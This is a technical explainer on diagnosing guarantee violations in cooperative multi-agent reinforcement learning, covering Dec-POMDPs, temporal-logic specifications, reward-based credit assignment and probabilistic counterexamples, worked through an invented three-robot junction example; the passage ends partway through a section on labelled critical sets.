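# Counterexamples for diagnosing failures in multi-agent reinforcement learning

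## Learned teams, guarantees and counterexamples

In reinforcement learning, a program acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several such programs, called agents, act in the same environment, and each agent's reward depends on what the others do. Applications include job scheduling in factories, traffic management, autonomous driving and teams of robots.

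A policy is the learned rule an agent uses to choose an action from what it observes. The policies of all agents in the team make up the joint policy. Training pushes the joint policy towards a high return, which is the reward accumulated over one episode. The people who deploy the team usually also want it to meet a precise requirement, for instance that the robots never collide, or that they collide in at most a stated fraction of runs. Such a requirement is called a guarantee, or specification. A counterexample is concrete evidence that the team violates it.

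### The formal model of a cooperative team

The usual mathematical model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, defines it as a tuple ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Oᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩ with these parts:

- I is a finite set of agents.
- S is the set of states, with a probability distribution for the initial state.
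- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i. A joint action **a** contains one action per agent.
- T(s, **a**, s′) is the probability that joint action **a** in state s leads to state s′.
- R(s, **a**) is the reward that the whole team receives.
- Oᵢ is the set of observations that agent i can receive.
- O(**a**, s′, **o**) is the probability that the agents receive the observations **o** after **a** has led to s′.
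- H is the horizon, the number of steps until the episode ends.
- γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

All agents act simultaneously, each on its own information. A local policy πᵢ maps agent i's history of actions and observations, hᵢ, to an action or to a probability for each action. The joint policy is the product of the local ones, π(**a** | **h**) = ∏ πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ). This matters for diagnosis because the agents choose independently given their histories, so they can coordinate only through what they have observed and what they learned in training. Some researchers use policies that depend only on the latest observation, but Amato warns that these can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory.

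Engineers train such teams because computing the best joint policy is infeasible in all but tiny cases. By Amato's count, an agent with two actions, two possible observations and a horizon of three steps has 2^(2³) = 256 deterministic policies, so three such agents have about 16.8 million joint policies. With a horizon of five steps, each agent has about 4.3 billion policies. After training, engineers only have to check whether one joint policy meets its guarantees.

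The problem is cooperative because it has a single reward function R. *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (2023) likewise describes a Dec-POMDP as a partially observable stochastic game in which every agent has an identical reward function. Many practical set-ups mix shared and individual rewards. In Simple Spread, one of the benchmarks used in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026), the agents must spread out over a set of landmarks. They share a penalty that grows with the distance from each landmark to its nearest agent, and an agent that hits another loses a point individually. Individual rewards can pull an agent away from the team's aim. A shared reward avoids that, but it is hard to work out who contributed what when every agent receives the same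 number. A good average shared reward can also hide a rare collision.

Training arrangements differ in what information is available during training and execution. Under centralised training and execution, one controller chooses every agent's action from everyone's observations. The controller's action and observation spaces grow exponentially with the number of agents. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that this arrangement strictly falls outside the Dec-POMDP model, which requires decentralised policies. Centralised training for decentralised execution is the most common choice, according to Amato. The training algorithm may use any available information, including the true state and the other agents' policies, but each agent afterwards acts only on its own history. Under fully decentralised training, each agent learns separately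 and treats the others as part of its environment.

Gross and colleagues use "centralised" in a narrower sense, for agents that share the weights of one neural network. Weight sharing complicates later repair because an update meant for one agent changes the policies of all the others. In *Counterexample-Guided Policy Refinement in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gangopadhyay, Dasgupta and Dey (2023) ran into this problem when they tried to correct trained teams.

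### Three robots at shared junctions

The following example illustrates these ideas with invented numbers. Robots A, B and C share a set of junctions, and at most one pair meets in any episode. When two robots meet, the one with the earlier letter always goes. The other waits unless it fails to see its partner, which happens 5% of the time. It then goes too, and the two collide. The operator permits a collision probability of at most 0.8% per episode.

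| Pair that meets | Probability of meeting | Robot that should wait | Probability of collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.12 | B | 0.12 × 0.05 = 0.006 |
| B and C | 0.06 | C | 0.06 × 0.05 = 0.003 |
| A and C | 0.02 | C | 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 |
| Any pair | 0.20 | | 0.010 |

Because no two pairs meet in the same episode, their collision probabilities can be added. The total is 1.0% of episodes, which breaks the team's guarantee.

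In the Dec-POMDP, the robots are the agents, "go" and "wait" are their actions, and the 5% is a probability in the observation function O. A robot that misses its partner receives the observation "nobody here" and acts as it would at an empty junction.

When the policies are fixed, the robots and their surroundings form a Markov chain, a model in which each state leads to the next with a known probability. *Counterexample Generation for Discrete-Time Markov Models* (Ábrahám, Becker and colleagues, 2014) defines such a chain as (S, s_init, P, L), where S is the set of states, s_init is the initial state, P gives the transition probabilities, and L labels each state with the propositions true in it, such as "collision". The probability of a finite path is the product of the transition probabilities along it. The path from the start through "A and B meet" (0.12) and "B misses A" (0.05) to the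 collision therefore has probability 0.006. If the policies have memory, each state must include the contents of that memory.

A recorded run of this kind, with its states and joint actions in order, is a trace.

### Three kinds of guarantee and what refutes each

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about how a run unfolds. The symbols used here are □ for "always", ◇ for "eventually" and ¬ for "not".

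A "never" guarantee, such as "no two robots ever collide", is written □¬collision. One finite trace that ends in a collision refutes it, however improbable that trace is. The run in which B misses A is such a trace. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, likewise define a violation of a temporal formula as the existence of at least one trajectory that does not satisfy it.

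Gangopadhyay and colleagues classify safety guarantees of this type by how many agents' states they involve. Local guarantees concern one agent (for example, a limit on its speed), mutual guarantees concern two (the distance between them), and global guarantees concern the whole team (the tilt of a package that several robots carry). This classification is useful, but it shows only where a failure appears, not necessarily what caused it. If one robot falls, the package may fall too, which violates the global guarantee even though the failure began with a single robot.

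The requirement "every robot eventually gets through its junction" is written ◇through_A ∧ ◇through_B ∧ ◇through_C, where ◇ means "eventually" and ∧ means "and". No finite trace can refute it, because a robot that is still waiting might cross at the next step. The counterexample has to be an infinite run, which Ábrahám and colleagues describe as a lasso, meaning a path that leads into a cycle and then repeats the cycle forever. Two robots that each wait for the other to move would produce one. The example team cannot get stuck like this, since the earlier-lettered robot always goes. Training episodes normally have a finite horizon, so the practical requirement is "within 50 steps", written ◇≤50. A single 50-step trace in which some robot has not crossed refutes this.

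The requirement "the probability of a collision is at most 0.8%" is written P≤0.008(◇collision) in probabilistic computation tree logic. No single trace can show a violation here, because even the most probable collision, between A and B, has probability 0.006, which is within the limit. *Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking* (Han, Katoen and Damman, 2009) calls one such trace an *evidence* and defines a counterexample as a set of evidences whose total probability exceeds the bound. Each trace in the set ends when the bad event first occurs, so none is the beginning of another and no probability is counted twice. The three kinds of collision have a total probability of 0.010, which exceeds 0.008, so together they form a counterexample.

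Such sets of paths can be large. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) notes that infinitely many paths may contribute to the probability of reaching a bad state. Han and colleagues prove that a finite set is always enough to refute a bound of the form "at most p", but refuting "less than p" may need an infinite one. In their example, a chain with a self-loop reaches the target with probability exactly one half, and only the infinite set of all paths to the target adds up to that value.

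Some guarantees set a minimum probability instead, for example "with probability at least 99.5%, all robots get through". *Significant Diagnostic Counterexamples in Probabilistic Model Checking* (2008) explains that a counterexample to such a guarantee consists of paths that do not satisfy the property. Here, it would be a set of traces in which some robot is left waiting, with a total probability above 0.5%.

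Whether a set of traces is a counterexample depends on the guarantee as much as on the team. The same three kinds of collision refute both □¬collision and P≤0.008(◇collision), but they would be acceptable to an operator who had set the limit at 1.2%. A bad episode therefore does not necessarily break a guarantee. Gross and colleagues count an episode as a failure when its return falls below a threshold derived from the team's typical returns. This criterion is sensible for benchmarks without a stated guarantee, but an episode can fall below the threshold without a collision.

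### Verification and falsification

Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan's *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems* defines verification and falsification for a model M that turns an initial state x₀ and an input signal u into an output y = M(x₀, u), with a specification φ that is true or false of each pair (u, y). Verification tries to prove that φ(u, y) is true for all x₀ and all u, while falsification tries to find some x₀ and some u for which it is false. Many procedures of either type are best-effort searches, so failing to find a proof does not show that the system is unsafe, and failing to find a violation does not show that it is safe.

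Model checking is a verification method. It exhaustively checks whether a mathematical model satisfies a guarantee, so it can prove or disprove the guarantee for a finite model, given enough time and memory. Falsification in simulation needs no such model of the policies and scales to much larger systems, but finding no counterexample doesn't prove that the guarantee holds. If the three robots have a 1% chance of colliding in each episode, the chance of seeing no collision in 100 independent episodes is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

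A single simulated collision refutes □¬collision, but checking the 0.8% bound requires counting collisions over many episodes. At a collision rate of 1.0%, the team will have about 10 collisions in 1,000 episodes on average, where the limit allows 8, and chance alone moves that count by about 3 in either direction. Distinguishing 1.0% from 0.8% therefore takes many thousands of episodes, or a direct calculation of the probability.

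A weakness of verification is that its proofs and counterexamples apply to a model of the system rather than the system itself. To keep the computation manageable, analysts often simplify the system in a way that adds behaviour it does not have. This can produce a spurious counterexample, a failure in the simplified model that the real policies cannot reproduce. Marzari and colleagues describe how this arises with recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step in a hidden state. Standard methods enclose the possible hidden states in too large a region, which may include states that no actual history would produce. Marzari and colleagues list cooperative teams among the field's open challenges, partly because each agent has its own history and a violation may depend on several histories at once.

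### What a diagnosis must answer

Suppose that the counterexample is genuine. Somebody still has to work out what to do about it, and that comes down to three questions.

An explanation of what failed includes the guarantee, the traces that violate it, and how far the probability exceeds the bound. The robots violate P≤0.008(◇collision) by 0.002, through collisions between three different pairs.

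Attribution assigns a failure to particular agents, actions or interactions, where an interaction is a combination of two or more agents' actions, in a given situation, that leads to a violation. In the most probable collision, B fails to see A and both go. If either had waited, they would not have collided. Gross and colleagues use the term "coordination failure" only for cases like this, in which the cause is incompatible choices rather than one agent's inability to act well in isolation, and they concede that a low return does not distinguish the two. The trace does not fully settle the cause either, because one engineer may blame B's sensor and another the convention that A never gives way.

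Refinement changes a trained policy so that known counterexamples no longer occur. The agent must be able to carry out the new behaviour using only its own observations. For example, telling B to wait whenever A is near does not help when B does not see A. The change must also preserve the other guarantees. If every robot waited at every junction, the probability of a collision would drop to zero, but no robot would ever get through.

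## What the team's reward can and cannot reveal about a failure

Developers usually judge a trained team by its average return, which training already produces. This average falls when robots collide, but only slightly if collisions are rare.

### How an average dilutes a rare collision

Suppose a collision lowers the three-robot team's return by 20 points, and returns have a standard deviation of 5 points across episodes. The robots collide in 1% of episodes, so collisions lower the mean return by 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 points, or 4% of a standard deviation.

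Suppose also that the operator knows exactly what the mean would be without collisions. A two-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a shift δ when the number of episodes is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ² = 7.85 × 25 / 0.04 ≈ 4,900.

Watching for collisions takes far fewer episodes. The chance of at least one collision in n independent episodes is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which reaches 95% at n = 299.

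The shift in the team's mean reward is proportional to the collision rate p, so as collisions become rarer, the number of episodes needed to detect the shift grows as 1/p², while the number needed to see one collision grows only as 1/p. At a collision rate of 0.1%, the operator would need about 490,000 episodes to detect the shift and 2,995 to have a 95% chance of seeing a collision.

These figures understate the number of episodes needed, because they assume the operator knows the collision-free mean. Operators rarely do, and estimating it from a second team doubles the requirement to about 9,800 episodes per team. The guarantee also allows some collisions, so the operator has to distinguish this team from one exactly at the 0.8% limit. A team at the limit loses 0.16 points on average, and this team loses 0.20. Detecting that 0.04 difference from rewards takes about 123,000 episodes, while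 counting collisions directly takes roughly 16,700.

A larger penalty would make the shift easier to see, but retraining with one produces a different team, and changing the penalty only at evaluation is an indirect way of counting collisions.

A drop of 0.2 points in the team's mean reward could also come from delay, without any collisions. If each step of delay subtracts one point, robots that cross 0.2 steps later on average lower the mean by that amount. A team that learns to cross 0.2 steps sooner on average but starts colliding in 1% of episodes has the same mean as before.

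Abdallah (2009), in *Why Global Performance is a Poor Metric for Verifying Convergence*, documented a related problem in a simulated network of 100 agents that passed tasks to their neighbours. The team aimed to minimise the average time a task spent in the system. Under one learning algorithm, GIGA-WoLF, this average seemed to settle after about 75,000 time steps and still looked stable at 200,000. Abdallah then calculated the entropy of each agent's policy, H(πₓ) = −Σ πₓ(y) log₂ πₓ(y), which measures how evenly agent x spreads its choices over its neighbours y. The mean entropy was still falling, so the policies were still changing. In a longer run, the team's performance began to deteriorate after about 250,000 steps, so the instability was visible in the individual policies well before it appeared in the team average. This is a single case study, and it concerns unstable learning rather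 than a broken guarantee.

### Why the average cannot name the pair

With p_AB for the probability that A and B collide, and likewise for the other pairs, the mean return is

E[R] = R₀ − 20 (p_AB + p_BC + p_AC),

where R₀ is the mean without collisions. This is one equation with three unknowns. If the A–B rate of 0.006 and the A–C rate of 0.001 trade places, the sum is still 0.010 and the mean is still R₀ − 0.2.

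But the two teams need different repairs. In the original team, B fails to see its partner in 0.6% of episodes and C in 0.4%. After the swap, B fails in 0.1% and C in 0.9%, so an engineer should check C's sensor first rather than B's.

If the rest of the return does not depend on which pair meets, the two teams have the same distribution of returns, including the same mean, variance and average over the worst 5% of episodes. Collecting more returns therefore does not help tell the teams apart.

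### Low returns and observed collisions

Developers can also look at the individual episodes with the lowest returns. Experiments by Gross and colleagues show why this is better than looking at the average and how much it still misses. They compared episodes from random starting states with episodes chosen by a genetic search, a filter based on the agents' value estimates, or both. They counted an episode as a failure if its return was within the lowest 5% of returns from the random episodes.

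In Coin Collector, two agents gather as many coins as they can from a grid in a limited time. In centralised training, the agents share one network.

| Choice of starting states | Average return | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 21.41 | 8.6% |
| Random, with filter | 23.56 | 13.2% |
| Genetic search | 23.71 | 15.3% |
| Genetic search, with filter | 27.55 | 25.0% |

The random episodes had a failure rate above 5% because many of them tied at the threshold. Every other set had a higher average return but also more failures, because it contained more extreme results in both directions. Anyone going by the average would conclude that the team did best on the last set, where a quarter of the episodes failed.

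Gross and colleagues suspect the genetic search rather than the filter. The agents' starting positions account for only 3–4% of the variance in return in this game, so the search was probably following noise. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because the second row shows the same pattern without genetic search. The pattern also did not recur when each agent had its own network, where genetic search raised the failure rate slightly, from 5.6% to 6.7%, without significantly changing the average. The study defines failure by return, so the Coin Collector result shows that an average can hide a tail of bad returns, but not that any guarantee was broken.

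In a second comparison, which comes closer to that question, Gross and colleagues checked 25,000 random episodes per training arrangement for visible coordination errors. In Simple Spread with two agents, the error was a collision. In Speaker Listener, one agent can only talk and the other must move to the right landmark, so an error meant that the listener ended up nearest a wrong landmark.

| Error and training | Low-return episodes | Other episodes |
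|---|---|---|
| Collision, centralised | 22.1% | 15.9% |
| Collision, decentralised | 47.6% | 21.7% |
| Wrong landmark, centralised | 98.6% | 64.5% |
| Wrong landmark, decentralised | 99.2% | 64.4% |

Errors are more common in low-return episodes in all four rows, so a low return is some evidence of miscoordination, but it is weak evidence. Under centralised training, 78% of the low-return episodes contained no collision. Low-return episodes make up about 5% of the total, so under centralised training they contain only 0.05 × 0.221 / (0.05 × 0.221 + 0.95 × 0.159), or about 7%, of all episodes with a collision. The figure for decentralised training is about 10%. A developer who reviewed only the low-return episodes would therefore miss at least nine in ten of the episodes with a collision, which is a worse problem for safety than reviewing some episodes without one.

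The reward function may explain part of this. Gross and colleagues state that their reward functions penalise collisions, but in Simple Spread the penalty is part of the individual reward. The average returns in their main comparison match those they report for a purely shared reward. If the agents in the collision comparison also had a purely shared reward, a collision lowered the return only indirectly, by keeping agents away from their landmarks. Even at full weight, a penalty of one point per collision would be small compared with average returns of about −57 (centralised) and −35 (decentralised).

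### Dividing the reward among the agents

Reward-based diagnosis could go beyond the team total by using credit assignment, which divides a shared reward among the agents that earned it. Researchers first developed credit assignment to speed up learning. *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems* reported an early experiment in which agents trained on the global reward took more than four times as long to converge as agents trained on individually tailored rewards, because the large number of agents diluted the global signal. If credit assignment can undo that dilution in training, perhaps it can also identify the agents behind a failure.

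The simplest division uses individual rewards, where each agent i has its own reward function rᵢ and its return is the discounted sum Gᵢ = Σₜ γᵗ rᵢ(sₜ, **a**ₜ) over the episode. Suppose that each robot in a collision loses 10 points. The average losses are then 0.07 for A, 0.09 for B and 0.04 for C. After the swap they are 0.07, 0.04 and 0.09, so individual rewards distinguish the two teams. The operator can also recover each pair's collision rate, which for A and B is (0.07 + 0.09 − 0.04) / 20 = 0.006.

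This works because three robots form exactly three pairs. Four robots form six pairs, and four average losses cannot determine six collision rates. If A collides with B in 0.5% of episodes and C collides with D in another 0.5%, each robot loses 0.05 points on average. The losses are the same if A collides with C and B with D at those rates instead.

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) point out in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* that individual rewards are often unavailable in cooperative tasks and often fail to encourage an agent to make a sacrifice for the team.

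**Difference rewards.** A difference reward compares what happened with what would have happened if agent i had taken a default action cᵢ while the others acted as before:

Dᵢ = r(s, **a**) − r(s, (**a**₋ᵢ, cᵢ)).

Here **a**₋ᵢ stands for the actions of all agents except i. If A and B collide in an episode, the default action is "wait", and we ignore the small penalty for waiting, then D_A = −20 − 0 = −20, D_B is also −20, and D_C is 0. A single episode is therefore enough to correctly identify the pair.

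However, the result depends on the default. If the default is "go", replacing A's action changes nothing and D_A is 0. Foerster and colleagues note that a suitable default can be hard to choose, and researchers are still working on the problem, as in *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026). The formula also uses only the immediate reward, so it misses an action that makes a collision unavoidable several steps later.

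**Counterfactual baselines.** Foerster and colleagues avoid the default action by averaging over everything the agent might have done. Their training method, COMA, learns a critic Q(s, **a**), which estimates the return that follows joint action **a** in state s. Each agent then receives the advantage

Advᵢ = Q(s, **a**) − Σ πᵢ(a′ᵢ | hᵢ) Q(s, (**a**₋ᵢ, a′ᵢ)),

where the sum runs over agent i's possible actions a′ᵢ and hᵢ is its history. In tests on StarCraft combat, COMA improved average performance over other methods of the same family.

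The formula fails to diagnose the robots' collision. When B misses A, it observes "nobody here" and goes with probability 1. The sum then has a single term, equal to Q(s, **a**), so B's advantage is zero, and the same is true of A. The formula assigns no blame to either robot because each did what its policy always does in that situation. If B were still exploring and waited 10% of the time, its advantage would be −20 − (0.9 × −20) = −2, so the amount of blame depends on how much B explores.

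This is not a flaw in a training method, whose purpose is to show which alternatives are worth trying more often. The newer *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) has the same purpose. It credits agent k with the team's return minus a baseline return without that agent, and proves that subtracting the baseline does not bias learning under an independence assumption. The proof has no bearing on whether an episode broke a guarantee.

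**Shapley values.** The Shapley value comes from game theory and averages an agent's contribution over all the groups, or coalitions, that it could join. Let v(S) be the expected return when only the agents in S take part. In a team N of n agents, the value of agent i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that excludes i. The values of all agents add up to the return of the whole team (when the empty coalition has value zero), and an agent that never changes the return gets zero.

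If we count only the robots' collision losses, the coalition values are v({A, B}) = −0.12, v({B, C}) = −0.06, v({A, C}) = −0.02 and v({A, B, C}) = −0.20. The Shapley values are −0.07 for A, −0.09 for B and −0.04 for C. They equal the individual losses above because the formula splits each pair's loss evenly, so they also fail to identify the colliding pairs in a team of four. The coalition values contain that information, since v({A, B}) isolates the loss from A and B, but averaging them into one number per agent loses it.

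### What the shares have diagnosed in practice

Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021), in *Collective eXplainable AI*, tested Shapley values on trained teams. In a chase game with three predators of different speeds, ranking the predators by Shapley value gave the same order as ranking them by number of catches. In Harvest, where six agents gather apples, one agent had a value close to zero. When they removed it, the team's reward stayed at about 450. The Shapley values had correctly identified a useless agent, which the team's reward alone could not have revealed.

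They also report that Shapley values are averages over many episodes and cannot explain a single episode or action. A single trace, by contrast, is enough to refute □¬collision. The values also failed to reflect when the agents collected their rewards, so a team could miss a deadline such as ◇≤50 without visibly changing them.

The choice of substitute for an absent agent also affects the calculated values. In Harvest, using a substitute that did nothing gave values that differed by 73.1 reward units on average from those obtained with one that copied a random teammate's actions. A substitute that does nothing may still affect the team, for example when a robot standing at a junction blocks the others.

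Exact Shapley values require a number of coalitions that grows exponentially with the size of the team. Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*, found that calculating them for one time step with 20 agents took about two hours. Their cheaper measure, Agent Importance, is the average difference reward over T time steps, with "do nothing" as the default action:

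Importanceᵢ = (1/T) Σₜ (rᵗ − rᵗ₋ᵢ).

It correlated strongly with the Shapley values and with the agents' true individual rewards, which the agents never observed. It also ranked the agents correctly in a foraging game with fixed skill levels of 1, 2 and 3.

Mahjoub and colleagues make the best case for using reward shares as a diagnostic. They used Agent Importance to investigate why one training algorithm, MAA2C, unexpectedly beat another, MAPPO, in a foraging task. They found that MAA2C's agents contributed more equally and suggest this as the reason. The evidence is thin because they compared only one training run of each algorithm. Unequal contributions are also not always a fault. In a combat scenario with several types of unit, they note that the best policy requires some soldiers to die early and contribute nothing afterward.

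Both studies diagnose poor performance. Reward shares alone cannot diagnose a violated guarantee, because they are calculated from the policies and the reward function, without reference to the guarantee. The robots' Shapley values are the same whether the limit is 0.8%, which this team exceeds, or 1.2%, which it meets.

Real rewards also cover more than collisions. If B's deliveries add 3 points per episode and A's and C's add 1 each, B's share is 2.91, which makes it look like the team's best member even though it is involved in 90% of the collisions.

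In *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shefin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) likewise object that Shapley values do not show how one agent's failure spreads to others. They disrupted agents at moments that their gradient-based tracing method rated critical or robust. Reward fell more at the critical moment in only 47.7–62.3% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. If the ratings were right, this suggests that reward is a poor guide to which moments matter.

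### Logging unsafe events separately

A developer can avoid most of these difficulties by leaving the reward unchanged and logging every collision, with its time and the robots involved. In the 4,900 episodes needed to notice a shift in the mean, the log would contain about 29 collisions between A and B, 15 between B and C, and 5 between A and C. The developer could easily use the log to tell the swapped team from the original, and the two teams of four from each other. For a known and reasonably frequent hazard, the log provides much of the information that the reward leaves out.

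Logging collisions is already a way of checking a guarantee. Developers have to define "collision" as a condition on the state, and they can then use the log to test both □¬collision (no collision ever occurs) and P≤0.008(◇collision) (the probability of a collision is at most 0.008) without using the reward. Gross and colleagues note that developers can replace the method's return threshold with an explicit check for unsafe events and keep the rest of the method.

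The developer still has to choose a useful event. Two of the games Gross and colleagues used have built-in conditions that end the episode in failure, but these occurred in every episode they recorded. All the testing methods therefore had the same failure rate, so the conditions could not be used to compare the methods.

A log also covers only the episodes that somebody has run. If 1,000 independent episodes contain no collision, the operator can be 95% confident that the collision rate is below about 0.3%. That is enough to conclude that the system meets the 0.8% limit, but not that it satisfies □¬collision, which requires that no collision ever occur.

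## How model checking turns a violated guarantee into a counterexample

Unlike a collision log, model checking covers every episode that the team's mathematical model allows, including those too rare to appear in testing, and it calculates the probability of a collision instead of estimating it. But the analyst has to supply the model, which requires knowing the Dec-POMDP's transition probabilities T and observation probabilities O, and keeping the number of states finite and small enough to compute with.

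### From trained policies to a Markov chain

Analysts call the Markov chain that a trained team forms with its environment the chain induced by the joint policy. Each of its states is a pair (s, **h**), where s is the state of the environment and **h** contains the histories of all the agents. Suppose the agents take joint action **a**, the environment moves to s′, and the agents then observe **o**. The chain moves to (s′, **h**′), where **h**′ is **h** with **a** and **o** added, and this transition has probability

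P((s, **h**), (s′, **h**′)) = π(**a** | **h**) × T(s, **a**, s′) × O(**a**, s′, **o**).

The analyst computes the first factor by feeding each agent's history into its trained network and multiplying the probabilities of the actions that make up **a**.

If every agent uses only its latest observation, **h** shrinks to those observations and the chain becomes much smaller. Several joint actions may then lead from one state to the same next state, and the analyst can add their probabilities. The sum is enough to compute the probability of a collision, but it hides which agent took which action, so for diagnosis it is better to keep a separate transition for each joint action.

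The chain can be large even for a small team. Three robots with 100 possible positions each have a million joint positions, and a fourth raises that to 100 million, not counting what the robots remember.

The chain for the three robots at their junctions needs only nine states: the start, three meetings, three states in which the robot that should wait has missed its partner, a collision, and a safe end.

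| From | To | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A and B meet | 0.12 |
| Start | B and C meet | 0.06 |
| Start | A and C meet | 0.02 |
| Start | Safe end | 0.80 |
| Each meeting | Partner missed | 0.05 |
| Each meeting | Safe end | 0.95 |
| Partner missed | Collision | 1 |

### The probability of reaching an unsafe state

Let U be the set of unsafe states, here just the collision, and let x_s be the probability of ever reaching U from state s. These probabilities are the unique solution of the following equations, which appear in Wimmer, Jansen and colleagues (2013), in *High-level Counterexamples for Probabilistic Automata*:

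- x_s = 1 if s is in U.
- x_s = 0 if no path leads from s to U.
- x_s = Σ P(s, s′) x_s′ for every other state, where the sum runs over all next states s′.

For the robots, we can work backwards from the collision. Each "partner missed" state has a value of 1, each meeting has a value of 0.05, and the start has a value of 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.010. This matches the earlier total and exceeds the permitted 0.008.

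Without the second rule, the equations can have more than one solution. Suppose two robots wait for each other forever, and the chain alternates between two states. The third rule then gives x₁ = x₂ and x₂ = x₁, which hold for any shared value between 0 and 1. The second rule sets both values to 0, which is correct because these robots never collide.

Loops are also where the equations are most useful. If robots that meet nobody drive on to the next junction, and the episode continues until some pair meets, the start leads back to itself with probability 0.80. Its equation becomes x = 0.80x + 0.010, so x = 0.05. This equation adds up the probabilities of infinitely many episodes, with a collision at the first junction, the second, the third and so on.

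The result is a single number, though, and does not show how the collisions happen. For guarantees without probabilities, a model checker usually finds a failing trace during its search. Ábrahám and colleagues point out that probabilistic counterexamples are not a by-product of the search and need their own algorithms.

### Finding the smallest set of traces

A single trace is rarely probable enough to exceed a probability limit by itself, especially in a long episode, because every random step makes the trace less probable. If each of 50 steps has probability 0.9, the whole trace has probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. No single such trace could show a violation of the 0.8% limit, even if every episode ended in a collision.

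So the counterexample has to be a set, and ideally one that is small enough to read. Han and colleagues find the smallest sufficient set by turning the task into a route-planning problem:

1. Connect every unsafe state to one new end state.
2. Give each transition the length −log P(s, s′).
3. Find the shortest path from the start to the end state, then the second shortest, and so on, adding up their probabilities.
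4. Stop as soon as the total exceeds the bound.

The logarithm works because the probability of a trace is a product, and −log(p × q) = −log p − log q. The length of a path is therefore minus the logarithm of its probability, and the shortest path is the most probable trace. With natural logarithms, the robots' three collisions have these lengths:

| Collision | Length | Probability | Running total |
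|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2.12 + 3.00 = 5.12 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| B and C | 2.81 + 3.00 = 5.81 | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| A and C | 3.91 + 3.00 = 6.91 | 0.001 | 0.010 |

The search stops after the second row because 0.009 is greater than 0.008. Two traces are enough to refute the guarantee, and they involve two interactions: A and B both go, and B and C both go.

Taking the most probable traces first always gives the smallest set. If a set of k traces left out a more probable one, swapping it in would raise the total probability without enlarging the set. Han and colleagues call a counterexample minimal if no other has fewer traces, and smallest if it also has the highest probability among the minimal ones. A smallest counterexample need not be unique. If A and C collided as often as B and C, either trace could come second, and two engineers running the same algorithm could get different pairs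 to investigate.

The total probability must exceed the bound, not just equal it. Zhao (2022) misstates the definition in *Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Apprenticeship Learning*, requiring only a total of at least p. Under that wording, the two traces above would be enough to refute a limit of 0.9%, when refuting it actually takes all three.

Dijkstra's algorithm finds the first path quickly, in a number of steps proportional to m + n log n for a chain with n states and m transitions. If the guarantee has a deadline, such as a collision within 50 steps, the search also has to count steps, and Han and colleagues adapt a different shortest-path method for that. The main difficulty is the number of paths the search may have to list, which can be exponential in the size of the chain. In a protocol for electing a leader among networked computers, Han and colleagues found that this number could grow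 doubly exponentially with the protocol's parameters.

For example, the robots that keep driving until they meet have a 5% probability of colliding. If the operator's limit is 4%, the smallest counterexample contains 19 traces. There are still only three kinds of collision, and traces of the same kind differ only in how many empty junctions come first. *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) lists this repetition as one of three problems with path sets, along with their size and the many very improbable traces in them.

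### Critical subsystems

One way to avoid the repetition is to present a piece of the chain instead of a list of traces. Jansen (2015) calls this piece a critical subsystem. It contains the initial state, some of the other states and some of the transitions between them, with their original probabilities. Any probability of moving to an omitted state is lost. The subsystem is critical if the probability of reaching an unsafe state within it still exceeds the bound.

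Dropping states can only remove paths to a collision, so a critical subsystem proves that the full chain also violates the guarantee. For the robots that keep driving, the analyst can replace the 19 traces with six states: the start with its loop, the A–B and B–C meetings, the two "partner missed" states that follow them, and the collision. Within these states, the collision probability is 0.009 / 0.20 = 4.5%, above the 4% limit.

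The reduction in size varies a lot in practice. Wimmer and colleagues report a model of Wi-Fi stations competing for a channel that has 96,420 states. The smallest critical subsystem they found within ten minutes had 121. In an Ethernet model with 7,958 states, the smallest they found still had 1,769, too many for an engineer to read through. The solver ran out of time before proving that either subsystem was minimal, so smaller ones may exist. Both systems are hand-written protocols, and a trained network may well produce a chain with less regular structure.

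### Labels for agents and their actions

A subsystem is still a collection of states, and an engineer can change a policy but not a state. Wimmer and colleagues therefore label transitions and look for the smallest set of labels whose transitions are enough to violate the guarantee. In their examples, the labels stand for commands or modules in the modelling language of PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker. If the analyst writes each agent as a module, a label can stand for an agent or for one thing an agent does.

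Each transition from s to s′ carries a set of labels L(s, s′), and each label ℓ has a weight w_ℓ. For a set of labels K, the analyst deletes every transition that has any label outside K. K is critical if the probability of reaching U through the remaining transitions still exceeds the bound λ. A smallest critical label set is a critical set with the lowest total weight.

In the robots' chain, we can label each transition that ends in a collision by what each of the two robots did. A robot that misses its partner behaves the same way whoever the partner is, so one label covers C's collisions with A and with B.

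| Collision | First label | Second label | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A takes priority | B goes, seeing nobody | 0.006 |
| B and C | B takes priority | C goes, seeing nobody | 0.003 |
| A and C | A takes priority | C goes, seeing nobody | 0.001 |

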